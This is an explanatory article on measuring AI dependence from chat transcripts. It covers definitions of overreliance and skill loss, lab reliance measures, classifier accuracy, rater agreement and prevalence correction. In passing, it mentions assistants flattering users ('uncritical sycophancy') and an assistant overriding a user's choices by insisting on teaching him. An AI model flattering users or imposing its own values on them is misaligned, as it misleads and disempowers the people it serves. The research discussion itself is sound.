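# What chat transcripts can and cannot show about dependence on AI

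## What transcripts record and what dependence means

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to draft emails, write software, prepare for exams and talk through personal problems. The company that runs an assistant keeps a *transcript* of each conversation, which includes the messages between user and assistant and their time and account data. Companies and outside researchers now analyse hundreds of thousands or millions of these transcripts at a time, mostly to find out what people use AI for. Some also look for signs that users rely on AI too much.

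Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported one pattern of this kind. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) sorted samples of Claude conversations into five types. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a complete task and Claude finishes it with little back-and-forth. In the other four, the user gives feedback as the work proceeds, works through the task jointly with Claude, asks for an explanation, or asks for comments on their own work. The directive share rose from 27% around the turn of 2025 to 39% in August 2025, mainly replacing joint work and explanations. Appel and colleagues suggested that the share may have risen because better models needed fewer corrections, users had more confidence in the AI, or different people were using Claude. But in January 2026 Anthropic reported that the collaborative types had grown back to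 just over half of conversations, and Anthropic (2026) found a further slight increase in data from that February.

A rise in directive use can be read in three ways. People may be accepting answers they should have checked, losing the ability to do the work, or delegating sensibly, as a manager does with a competent colleague. Suppose a user pastes in meeting notes, asks for a summary to send to a client, and closes the window when the summary appears. The transcript would be identical in each of the three cases. The user might send the summary unread, with the wrong delivery date in it. The user might have written such summaries easily two years ago and be unable to now. Or the user might check the summary against the notes, correct a line in the email program, and still be a good writer.

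The distinction matters outside research because each case calls for a different response. The first user needs to check more, the second needs practice, and the third should carry on. If a company adds a warning or an extra click to stop careless users, it also wastes careful users' time. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that regulators cannot put rules on overreliance into effect without precise measures of when and where it occurs. A few companies hold the data needed for such measures, and Anthropic (2026) concedes, in a post on opening its data to outsiders, that the analyses AI companies publish often answer the companies' own questions.

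### The terms

*Reliance* means acting on what the AI produced, whether or not that was wise. A cook who asks an assistant to convert cups to grams and weighs the flour accordingly has relied on it. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. Someone short of time may rely on an answer without trusting it much.

*Overreliance* is accepting AI output that is wrong. For example, a traveller asks whether a trip requires a visa, is wrongly told that it does not, and books the flight. A stricter definition also requires that the person would have done better without the AI. The traveller's case meets that definition if they would otherwise have checked the embassy's website, but not if they would have guessed wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues use the word more widely, for any undesirable delegation, such as letting the AI make a decision that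 the user ought to make. This wider sense covers more of what people worry about, but it is harder to apply because an assessor must first settle which decisions a person ought to keep. The opposite mistake, ignoring AI output that is right, is *underreliance*. A warning that also led people to reject correct answers would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

*Dependence* is a state in which a person functions worse, or is distressed, when the AI is unavailable. An office worker who cannot answer a routine complaint while the service is down is dependent in this sense, even if every answer the AI gave was correct. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude conversations, uses a four-step scale. At the lowest step, the AI is one tool among many. In a mild case, the person checks it habitually or feels uncomfortable without it, but still copes. In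 a moderate case, the person has difficulty functioning without it, and in a severe case, the person cannot get through the day. Because each step describes what happens in the AI's absence, the direct test is a *deactivation experiment*, in which randomly chosen users give up AI for a set time.

Dependence and overreliance can occur separately. Ibrahim and colleagues describe overreliance as a failure of judgment on a single occasion, and overdependence as a lasting pattern of substituting the machine's processes for one's own judgment and learning. The traveller at the check-in desk, for example, overrelied on an assistant once but may never use one again.

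*Unaided performance* is how well a person does a task without AI. *Skill loss* means that a person's unaided performance is lower than it would have been had they not used AI. No one can observe how they would have performed in that case, so an earlier test score is only a stand-in. A student who lets an assistant write every essay may write a little better in June than in September and still have lost skill in this sense, because a year of ordinary practice would have taught them far more. A retired bookkeeper whose arithmetic has grown rusty has not lost skill in this sense if it would have grown just as rusty without AI.

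Losing a skill is not always harmful. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. In their view, such a loss matters when the skill was integral to seeing the world accurately or acting on one's own values. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly accept relying on a calculator instead of mental arithmetic, because a calculator is reliable, replaces one narrow skill, and usually does little damage when something goes wrong. They doubt that the same reasoning applies to AI assistants, which can take over writing, reasoning and judgment together and which they regard as not yet reliably correct in those areas. People also need judgment to notice an assistant's mistakes. This concern about judgment will hold up better than the one about reliability as models improve.

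*Healthy delegation* means handing over work in a way that keeps the results at least as good as before, lets someone catch failures, and preserves the skills the person needs. A shop owner meets all of these conditions if an AI assistant translates product labels into Spanish and a Spanish-speaking employee reads them before printing. Without the employee, the translations might be just as good, but nobody would notice if one left out an allergen. The term applies to a person doing a particular task, so the same shop owner might delegate translation in a healthy way but not tax preparation.

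### What a provider's log holds and what it lacks

Privacy policies give a fair idea of what a provider stores. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists account details, the user's inputs, the AI's outputs, dates and times of access, and the conversation related to any thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, lists among other things the time of each request, the features a person uses, when they submit feedback, their country and their type of device. Anthropic's studies also use sign-up dates and records of which model produced each answer.

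| In the log | What an analyst can learn from it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Text of requests and answers | The task, follow-up questions, complaints and corrections | Whether the user acted on the answer |
| Date and time | How often, and at what hours, someone uses the account | What the user did between sessions |
| Account details | Country, free or paid plan | The user's skill at the task; whether several people share the account |
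| Sign-up date | How long ago the user joined | Earlier experience with other assistants |
| Model | Whether behaviour changed when a new model arrived | Whether the same user would have behaved differently with the old one |
| Thumbs rating | Whether the user liked the answer | Whether the answer was correct; what people who never rate answers think |

Two terms that recur in this research are based on the sign-up date. *Tenure* is the time since a user signed up; Anthropic, for example, counts six months or more as high tenure. A *cohort* is a group of users who signed up in the same period. Analysts can track a cohort's activity over time, and OpenAI reported that cohorts of ChatGPT users become more active as they age.

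The log lacks four things that bear on the claims people most want to make about dependence. The first is what the user could already do without help. A request for help with a simple sum may come from an engineer saving ten seconds or from someone who never learned how to do it.

The log also lacks nearly every *offline outcome*, meaning anything that happens outside the chat, such as what the user did with an answer. Users sometimes return and mention an outcome. Sharma and colleagues treat a remark of regret about having followed the AI's advice as a sign that harm occurred, but they warn against drawing conclusions from its absence. A person may regret following the advice and never come back to say so, or may never realise that it was bad. Transcripts can therefore provide some evidence of harm but very little evidence of its absence.

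Third, Claude transcripts don't show people's use of rival assistants. When a user's Claude conversations dwindle, Anthropic can't tell from the transcripts whether the user went back to working alone or moved everything to ChatGPT. It also can't distinguish a light user of AI from a heavy user who brings only one kind of task to Claude.

Finally, a transcript records only the time a person spends using the assistant, whereas dependence shows when they cannot use it. A four-day gap in the log might mean that the person was on holiday, or that their laptop broke and they struggled without the assistant. Any information in the transcript about how they coped is their own account, usually given after they regain access.

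Transcripts from newer products record even less of what the user does. In a June report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) states that chat transcripts "no longer fully capture" that use, because many sessions now consist of long tasks that the AI carries out by itself. The median chat that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, counting sessions in Anthropic's Cowork product as chats. In Claude Code, a tool built for handing over longer jobs, the median session that produced one had a single human message. An analyst therefore has far fewer messages in which to look for signs that the Claude Code user checked the work, even though that user may have read the finished post carefully.

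### One conversation, one user, millions of conversations

Analysts can study the same log at three levels. A single conversation can show how someone framed a request and whether they questioned the reply. One user's history, meaning all the conversations on an account in order, can show changes over time, such as a shift from asking for explanations to asking only for finished work. An aggregate gives shares and counts over many conversations. To produce it, analysts run a *classifier*, a language model or other program that assigns each conversation to a category, and add up the results.

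Transcript studies try to estimate *prevalence*, the share of conversations, or of users, to which a label truly applies. It matters greatly which share an author means, because a label that fits 1% of conversations may describe a few people all day or many people occasionally. Telling these cases apart requires user histories.

Aggregates can also change when no individual does. Suppose that long-standing users always hand over the whole task in 27% of their conversations, while newcomers do so in 51%. Once newcomers account for half of all conversations, the overall share is 39%. Appel and colleagues reported the 27% and 39% figures, but this explanation for them is invented, and in it nobody's reliance grows. The arrival of newcomers would then be a *confound*, another cause that could produce the same pattern in the data. Two other confounds are common. *Task mix* is the shares of different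 kinds of task in a set of conversations. If translation requests become more popular, directive use will rise, since a translation rarely needs discussion. *Churn* is users leaving a service, so that later data describe only those who stayed.

User histories would remove some of this doubt, but analysts seldom have them, mainly because of privacy rules. Sharma and colleagues state that privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts, so they studied how an exchange might affect a person in a given situation, not the person's lasting capacities. OpenAI, by contrast, publishes recurring aggregate statistics on ChatGPT, which it sums up with the phrase "We share patterns, not people." Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a tool, since renamed Anthropic Insights, in which a model reads the conversations and human analysts see only summaries of groups of them. Staff may look into an individual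 account to enforce safety rules, but not for research.

Outside researchers work under the same limits. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says that they receive descriptions of groups with counts, and that the system drops any group that is too small. Each study draws its own random sample from its own time window, so nobody can follow a user from one study to the next. This helps protect users, and Anthropic states that it would have to reconsider the risk of someone identifying them if it ever supported longitudinal research. It judges each release by draft European guidelines on anonymity, under which no combination of attributes may be unique to one person, no outsider may be able to match the data to information held elsewhere, and the data may not support a specific conclusion about an individual. A two-year chat history is useful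 for studying dependence because it all belongs to one person, but that also makes it dangerous to release. If it mentions a job, an illness and a home town, it would have trouble meeting these criteria.

Because the provider holds the accounts, it can go further and attach the sign-up date to each conversation. It can then compare long-time users with newer ones, although this compares different people at one moment and doesn't follow anyone over time. For its June report, Anthropic linked each respondent's survey answers to a random sample of up to 20 of their sessions. Those sessions came from a few weeks in May and June, which is long enough to describe a person's habits but too short to show a skill declining.

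## What must be true for each kind of claim

A few weeks of someone's sessions may support one claim about them but be useless for another. Stating each claim as a quantity that someone could in principle measure makes the difference clear.

*Overreliance* becomes a probability (P):

> overreliance = P(user follows the AI, given that the AI is wrong)

Only the wrong answers count. If an assistant gives someone 20 wrong answers in a year and they act on 5, overreliance is 25%, however many right answers they also accepted. The stricter version adds a condition:

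> strict overreliance = P(user follows the AI, given that the AI is wrong and the user alone would have been right)

Suppose this user could have answered 10 of the 20 questions correctly, but followed the AI to a wrong answer on one of those. Strict overreliance is then 10%. The other four don't count because the user would have got them wrong anyway. Researchers use both definitions, and *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) quotes one of each from earlier work.

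*Skill loss* is the difference between two scores on a test taken without AI, both for the same person on the same date:

> skill loss = unaided score the person would have had without AI use − unaided score after AI use

If the student who had an assistant write every essay scores 64 in June, but would have scored 75 after a year of ordinary practice, the skill loss is 11 points. Nobody can observe the 75, so trials compare the average scores of randomly formed groups.

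*Healthy delegation* requires three conditions to hold together, so it has no single formula. Average results must be at least as good as without the AI, someone must catch failures before they do serious damage, and the person must lose almost none of any skill they need or want to keep. The user can catch a failure by rejecting a wrong answer, or a colleague can spot it later, so a careless user with careful colleagues may still meet the second condition.

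Some drop in functioning is normal when any useful tool becomes unavailable, so anyone who claims *dependence* has to say how large a drop counts.

A high rate of overreliance does not rule out sensible delegation. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person never checks, overreliance is 100% because they accept every wrong answer, even though only one answer in 100,000 is wrong. Fok and Weld would therefore judge reliance by the person's strategy rather than by the outcome of a single case. The strategy is sound if the person defers to whichever party is more likely to be right. Fok and Weld acknowledge that performance may still suffer if people misjudge how their own accuracy compares with the AI's. A rate of overreliance is hard to interpret without knowing how often the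 AI is wrong and how serious its errors are.

### How laboratory studies measure reliance

In the usual experiment, participants answer a question, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built two measures on this sequence. They used only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differed:

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
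|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance (strict) |

When a person's first answer is wrong and the AI's advice is right, *relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switches to the advice. When the first answer is right and the advice is wrong, *relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the person keeps their answer. Strict overreliance is one minus relative self-reliance, using the first answer as evidence of what the person would have done alone.

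Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who had to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. They chose 16 reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict kept their own answer against wrong advice 72% of the time, so their strict overreliance was 28%. They switched to right advice only 30% of the time, which made underreliance the bigger problem. In a second group, the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict. Switching to right advice rose to 39%, a borderline significant difference, and resistance to wrong advice hardly changed. Almost none of this could be seen from final accuracy alone, which was 54% in the first group and 56% in the second.

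Schemmer and colleagues left out cases in which the AI confirmed the person's first answer, because nobody can tell whether a person who then keeps that answer is relying on the AI or on themselves. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the same point. Other researchers include these cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that about ten used an older scheme, which matches the looser definition and counts a person as overreliant if they start out wrong, receive wrong advice and stay wrong. Two studies can therefore report different rates of overreliance for identical behaviour.

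In 20 of the 22 studies, participants gave a first answer. This step is informative but somewhat artificial. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) object in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that many real decisions don't include it, and that people may stick to their first guess.

The sequence also fits a quiz better than a chat. Ibrahim and colleagues give three reasons. A conversation has no single moment of decision, because the AI's first reply shapes the user's second request. An answer can be partly right, so a user may keep the outline of a letter but delete a false claim in it. Tasks such as career advice often have no agreed standard for a correct answer.

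Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the user's final version and whether the user achieved their goal, checking weeks later if necessary. They would count a person who relies on the AI and misses the goal as overreliant. This measure is easier to apply to open-ended work, but it doesn't compare the result with what would have happened otherwise. Someone who sends an AI-drafted job application and is rejected would count as overreliant even if the job had already gone to an internal candidate.

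The laboratory sequence consists of a person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer, but a transcript reliably contains only the advice. The first answer is missing unless the user pastes in their own attempt, and the final answer is usually given outside the chat. An analyst also has to work out whether the advice was right. They can check a sum, but not a summary of a meeting they did not attend. Experimenters avoid this problem when they plant the errors themselves, as Liu and colleagues did.

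Evidence on whether people catch AI mistakes is also scarce outside transcripts. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on how consumers treat false answers from such advisers, found few direct studies in real settings. Nearly every study it covered measured reliance in some form, but many did not measure whether people doubted or checked the AI's answers.

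### What follows from an acceptance rate

Suppose an analyst can count how often a user accepts the AI's output, and the user accepts 95 outputs out of 100. Whether this shows blind trust depends on how many of the 100 were wrong.

Overreliance here is the share of wrong outputs that the user accepted. If the user rejected 5 outputs and 10 were wrong, the user accepted at least 5 wrong ones, so overreliance is at least 50%. It could be 100% if all 5 rejected outputs were good. If only 2 outputs were wrong, the user may have rejected both or neither, so overreliance could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

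More generally, let *a* be the share of outputs the user accepts and *e* the share that are wrong:

> lowest possible overreliance = 1 − (1 − a)/e, or 0 if that is negative
>
> highest possible overreliance = a/e, or 1 if that is greater than 1

The lower bound on overreliance, the share of wrong outputs that a user accepts, is above zero only when there are more wrong outputs than rejections. If a user rejects 5 of 100 outputs and 50 are wrong, the user accepted at least 45 of those 50, so overreliance is at least 90%. As models make fewer errors, we can infer less about overreliance from a high acceptance rate. The bounds are wider under the strict definition, which counts only the wrong outputs where the user would have been right alone. If 10 outputs are wrong and the user would have been right alone on 4 of them, the 5 rejections could include all 4 or none, so overreliance could be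 anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Acceptance and overreliance can move in opposite directions. A user might receive 100 outputs one year, 20 of them wrong, and reject 15 of the wrong ones but accept everything else. Acceptance is then 85% and overreliance is 25%. The next year, a better model gets 5 outputs in 100 wrong, and the user rejects 4 of those and accepts the rest. Acceptance has risen to 96%, while overreliance has fallen to 20%.

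The quality of the finished work is just as uncertain. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example of ten yes-or-no decisions in which the AI is right about seven and a person accepts seven of its recommendations. If the person rejects the three wrong recommendations, all ten final decisions are correct. If the person instead rejects three right ones, only four final decisions are correct.

People can accept AI advice more often without getting better at judging it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people advice on used-car prices from an AI that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. Some participants could see both assessments. When the two agreed, participants followed the advice more often, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Participants became no better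 at telling good advice from bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss caused by relying on the AI too much or too little overall from the loss caused by failing to distinguish the cases in which it is right. An acceptance rate is mainly evidence about the first. To narrow the bounds, an analyst has to find out which outputs were wrong and what the user did with them.

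### One transcript, three users

In a hypothetical transcript, a user asks for a database query that lists every customer who ordered at least twice in the past 90 days. The assistant writes one. The user replies "perfect", and the conversation ends.

The user may be a database engineer who writes such queries every week. She reads the answer, confirms it is right and saves ten minutes. She would have noticed if the query had counted cancelled orders by mistake. Having AI write one query will not weaken her skill, but relying on it for several years might, and finding out would require testing her without AI.

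The user may instead be a student with a homework exercise. The AI's query is correct, so he has no mistake to follow and there is no overreliance. But the exercise was meant to teach him to write queries, and he has learned nothing from it. If he does every exercise this way, he will score lower in the exam than if he had worked through them himself. By the formula above, that is skill loss, even though he never had the skill.

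Or the user may be a sales manager who needs the list for a mailing. He has never written a query and never planned to, so he would score zero unaided whether or not he had used AI, and he has lost no skill. Whether he is delegating in a healthy way depends on what would happen if the query were wrong. Some answers are easy for anyone to check, such as Fok and Weld's example of a path drawn through a maze, which a person can trace much faster than they could find it. The sales manager can't easily check the query because he can't read it. If a colleague compares the list with last month's, someone will probably catch a mistake. If nobody catches it, the company will write to the wrong customers.

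In that case, the manager has overrelied under the loose definition but not the strict one, because he would have produced no query alone. The strict definition seems too lenient if he would otherwise have asked an engineer. A study that uses it should specify whether "alone" means without any help or only without AI.

A classifier has no basis for labelling these three users differently. Even "perfect" is ambiguous, because the user may have typed it after running the query and checking the list, or after only a glance. Other conversations on the account might show which of the three the user is, for instance if the student pastes in whole exercise sheets, but they would not contain his exam result.

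### When losing a skill is harmless, and who decides

The third condition for healthy delegation refers to skills a person needs or wants, and people disagree about which those are. Sharma and colleagues give navigating by the stars as an example of a skill that someone with satellite navigation can lose without harm. But after the U.S. Naval Academy dropped star navigation in 2006, the Navy's top officer ordered it restored. Michigan Public (2016) reported that fears about the security of the Global Positioning System were among the reasons. When an instructor asked a class of 20 midshipmen who had ever found their position by the stars, one halfheartedly raised her hand and another wavered.

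These midshipmen had never learned the skill, just as the student with the database exercise never learned to write queries. Their case limits how far the example extends but does not refute it. A driver whose satellite navigation fails can stop and ask the way, but a ship's crew in mid-ocean has nobody to ask. Whether a loss is harmless depends on how likely the tool is to fail, what happens if it does, and whether someone else can step in.

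Sharma and colleagues lean towards letting the individual decide. They think each person must discover their own values, and they do not treat deference as bad in itself, since children reasonably defer to their parents and some adults choose to give others authority over them. They warn that an AI that substitutes its own values for the user's may disempower the user, however good the intentions. It would follow that the sales manager may decide that queries are not worth learning, and that an assistant that insisted on teaching him would be overstepping.

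This position is weaker when other people bear the consequences. The Navy did not let each officer choose, because a whole crew depends on whoever is navigating. The position is also weaker for people who cannot yet tell what a skill is worth. The student may be glad to avoid queries now and regret it at a job interview in three years, which is one reason teachers set exercises that students would rather skip. The loss of judgment that worries Ibrahim and colleagues is even harder to address, because someone whose judgment had declined would struggle to tell whether the loss mattered.

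Anyone who calls a loss of skill harmful or harmless should therefore name the skill, who would need it and when. Transcripts seldom contain all of this information. Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment because users' values and actions often do not appear in the text. The table lists the data each claim requires.

| Claim | Quantity | Data required |
|---|---|---|
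| Overreliance | Share of the AI's wrong answers that the user follows | Which answers were wrong; what the user did with each of them |
| Strict overreliance | The same share, counting only questions the user would have got right alone | As above, plus the user's own answer before seeing the AI's |
| Skill loss | Unaided score the person would have had without AI use, minus unaided score after it | Tests taken without AI, by people who used it and by a comparable group who did not |
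| Healthy delegation | Results compared with those without AI; share of failures caught; loss of skills the person needs or wants | Quality of finished work with and without AI; a record of failures and whether anyone caught them; unaided test scores; a stated view of which skills matter, and to whom |
| Dependence | Change in functioning or distress when the AI becomes unavailable | Observations of the same or comparable people with and without access |

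## Collecting and labelling transcripts, and correcting for labelling errors

Claims about dependence often start from the percentage of conversations in which the user shows signs of needing the AI. People can't read millions of conversations to calculate that percentage, so a language model labels them. The percentage then depends on which conversations the model labels, what question it answers about each one, and how often it answers wrongly.

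### From a sample to a published percentage

Sharma and colleagues used Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, to look for signs of dependence, among other things. They began with a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. Consumer samples exclude accounts that companies buy for their staff, so the results miss workers who rely on Claude only through an employer's account.

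Next, a small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened the sample. It discarded conversations irrelevant to the study, such as purely technical requests, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations (7.35%). A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then read each one and answered a fixed set of questions about it. Screening first saved money because the larger model had fewer conversations to read.

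Anthropic calls each such question a *facet*. The answer may be a choice from a list, a number or a short description. An ordinary program can answer the simplest facets, such as how many messages the user sent. The system only has to count multiple-choice answers, but it has to group descriptions. It converts each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then groups descriptions with similar embeddings into clusters, and a model writes a title and summary for each cluster.

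Before an analyst sees any clusters, the system drops those that are too small and uses a model to remove any whose summary contains private details. Anthropic audited a run on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final clusters.

Clusters help researchers discover what people do, but they are a poor basis for measuring how common each use is. Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring prevalence with fixed categories and using clusters to show what each category contains.

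### The four-level scale

For dependence, Sharma and colleagues used their four-level scale, which they call "reliance and dependency". They gave the model a definition of each level along with invented examples, such as these:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| None | Someone wants talking points for a pay review and is confident in their case |
| Mild | Someone revising for a medical exam now finds it strange to study alone |
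| Moderate | Someone returns three times in a day about a conflict with their boss because nothing else calms them |
| Severe | Someone no longer trusts their own judgment and feels compelled to ask about every decision, including lunch |

Sharma and colleagues instructed the model to rely on what the user explicitly wrote. Long conversations, frequent visits and questions about many parts of life do not count as dependence by themselves. These rules prevent the model from labelling every enthusiastic user as dependent, but they also mean that the scale captures only dependence that users mention. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided would be rated "none" unless they said so. The instructions also exclude extensive technical use without emotional dependence.

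Some examples also assume more information than the model has. One example of moderate dependence involves 15 to 20 conversations about a relationship over three months, but the model reads a single transcript and can know about the others only if the user mentions them. The boundaries between levels of dependence are not entirely clear either. One example of severe dependence is a person with depression whose basic functioning is intact, although "severe" is supposed to mean that someone cannot function without the AI. Careful readers could disagree about such a case, so it matters how the labels were checked.

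### How closely the labels match human judgment

The accuracy figure readers of Clio studies are most likely to see is 94%. Anthropic obtained it by generating 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics and testing whether Clio could recover the topics, a test on which guessing would have scored 5%. But it is much easier to recognise that a conversation is about tax than that the user is dependent, and Anthropic says nobody should cite the figure to support labels for a user's emotional state or the model's behaviour.

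Sharma and colleagues tested their scales separately. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, including the one for dependence, and these 350 ratings were compared with the model's. The model's rating matched the person's exactly in 74% of cases and was within one level in 96%.

Agreement within one level can be high even if a classifier is useless. Suppose that 97% of conversations should be rated "none", 2% "mild" and 1% something worse. A program that always answers "none" comes within one level in 99% of cases. Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem by adding conversations that an earlier classifier had rated severe, so their test set was not mostly "none". If the four levels were equally common, a program that always answered "mild" would come within one level 75% of the time, which is clearly worse than the model's 96%.

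Counting ratings within one level as agreement can hide errors that change the results. If a study reports the share of conversations rated moderate or severe, a classifier that raises every mild case to moderate will inflate that share while scoring 100% within one level. Exact agreement is more informative, and about one in four of the model's ratings differed from the human's. The test used only one human rater, so it can't show whether a second person would have agreed with the first more often than the model did.

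A larger test of the screen used 5,000 conversations. The screen kept 88% of those that the full classifier rated moderate or severe on any scale, and 91% of those it rated moderate or severe on dependence or one of three related scales. The test compared the screen with this larger model, not with a person, so a case that both models missed would not count as an error. Losses at the two stages also compound. If the screen keeps 91% of dependent users' conversations and the classifier recognises 90% of those, the whole process finds about 82%.

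Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) did use two human raters, and found that people themselves disagreed. They were studying Microsoft's Bing Copilot assistant and wanted to know whether the AI had completed the user's task. To test their classifier, each of them independently labelled conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. For the 254 conversations that both labelled, the results were:

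| | Second rater: not completed | Second rater: partially | Second rater: completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: not completed | 15 | 7 | 51 |
| First rater: partially | 1 | 12 | 30 |
| First rater: completed | 1 | 7 | 130 |

They agreed on 157 conversations, or 62%. Some of that agreement would have arisen by chance, because both often chose "completed": the first rater in 54% of cases and the second in 83%. Two people choosing at random with those frequencies would both say "completed" 45% of the time. Adding chance agreement on the other two labels brings the total to 49%. Cohen's *kappa* measures how far actual agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the greatest possible excess:

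> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
>
> kappa = (0.62 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.25

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The classifier's kappa was 0.29 with one rater and 0.12 with the other. Most of the disagreement between the two raters came from conversations without a real task, such as one where the user typed "Hi" and the AI asked how it could help. Only one rater called these completed. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore interpreted the label as mostly showing whether the user had a concrete task.

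Hicke and Tomlinson drew equal numbers of test conversations from each of the classifier's three labels, so unusual cases were overrepresented. After adjusting for this, they estimated that the raters would agree with the classifier on 72% and 81% of all WildChat conversations. These figures are much higher than the unadjusted ones because ordinary conversations are easier to label. When a label is rare, overall agreement can be far higher than agreement on where the label applies. If two people each flag 10 conversations out of 1,000 and have 5 of them in common, they agree on 99% of the conversations but on only half of each other's flags, and kappa is about 0.49.

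Labels for subject matter are more reliable. Hicke and Tomlinson cite earlier work with similar instructions, in which a model's agreement with human consensus reached a kappa of 0.70 for subject area and 0.57 for the user's purpose. Judging whether someone is dependent is more like judging whether a task was completed, because the answer depends on what the words mean and on facts outside the text.

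### When outsiders write the questions

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies with Anthropic Insights. The groups were a laboratory at Stanford University, another at the University of Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group received aggregate results on about 250,000 conversations, and the conversations in METR's study came from Claude Code. Anthropic could review the work for privacy, safety, confidential information and accuracy, but had no other say in the findings.

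Results were sensitive to how a group worded its questions. Poor wording could result in misleading categories, and these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying chats. Anthropic's researchers deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't, because every new set of results needed another privacy review. Instead, they tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations.

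Anthropic removed the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled the model. It also notes that a model that has to answer a question about every conversation will do so even without evidence. For example, if the question is about users' attitudes to running, the model might infer from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers to sit still. A question about dependence therefore needs an explicit option for "no sign of this".

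The second problem is exaggeration. Anthropic's instructions for describing clusters encourage the model to name harmful behaviour clearly, and the model tends to find fault when asked about harms. It may describe ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". This helps analysts find problems they might otherwise overlook, but it inflates any count based on the descriptions.

METR could check some of its labels. It asked Claude to estimate how long tasks would have taken without AI, and it found that such estimates correlated with known times from an earlier study of software developers. Nobody has an equivalent record of which Claude users are truly dependent.

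### Why so many flags for a rare label are wrong

How far we can trust a count depends on the classifier's *sensitivity*, the share of true cases it flags, and its *false-positive rate*, the share of other conversations it flags by mistake. False positives often follow a pattern. For example, Anthropic found that its safety classifiers sometimes flagged job seekers who wanted advice on their own CVs, because the CVs contained personal information. A classifier for dependence might similarly flag a user who jokes that they would be lost without the AI.

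Suppose that 0.1% of 1.5 million conversations show severe dependence, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of only 0.1%:

| | Truly severe | Not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 1,499 | 2,849 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 1,497,001 | 1,497,151 |
| Total | 1,500 | 1,498,500 | 1,500,000 |

Only 47% of the flags are right. The estimated prevalence is 0.19%, almost double the true rate, even though the classifier labels 99.9% of conversations correctly. If 5% of conversations were severe, the same classifier would produce 67,500 true flags and 1,425 false ones, and 98% of its flags would be right.

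Engineers at Pinterest faced the same problem when they used a language model to estimate how often users see content that breaks the site's rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain that the false-positive rate matters far more than sensitivity when the content is rare. Missing a tenth of true cases lowers the estimate by a tenth, but a false-positive rate equal to the true prevalence roughly doubles it. They also note that most of their false positives are borderline material, so an inflated estimate still reflects content users would rather not see. An inflated estimate of dependence might be similarly informative if most false positives were moderate cases, but not if they were jokes.

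Even when a classifier flags very few conversations, most of its flags can be wrong. Sharma and colleagues also built classifiers for signs that harm had actually occurred, such as regret about following the AI's advice, but could test them on only a handful of true examples. They argued that a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many spurious detections when they scanned a larger set of conversations. A low number of detections does limit the false-positive rate, since a classifier that flags 0.19% of conversations can't have a false-positive rate much above 0.19%. In the table, however, more than half of those flags are wrong.

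### Correcting the count

If the two error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true prevalence. The flagged share has two parts:

> flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models:

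> prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)
>
> prevalence = (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.1%

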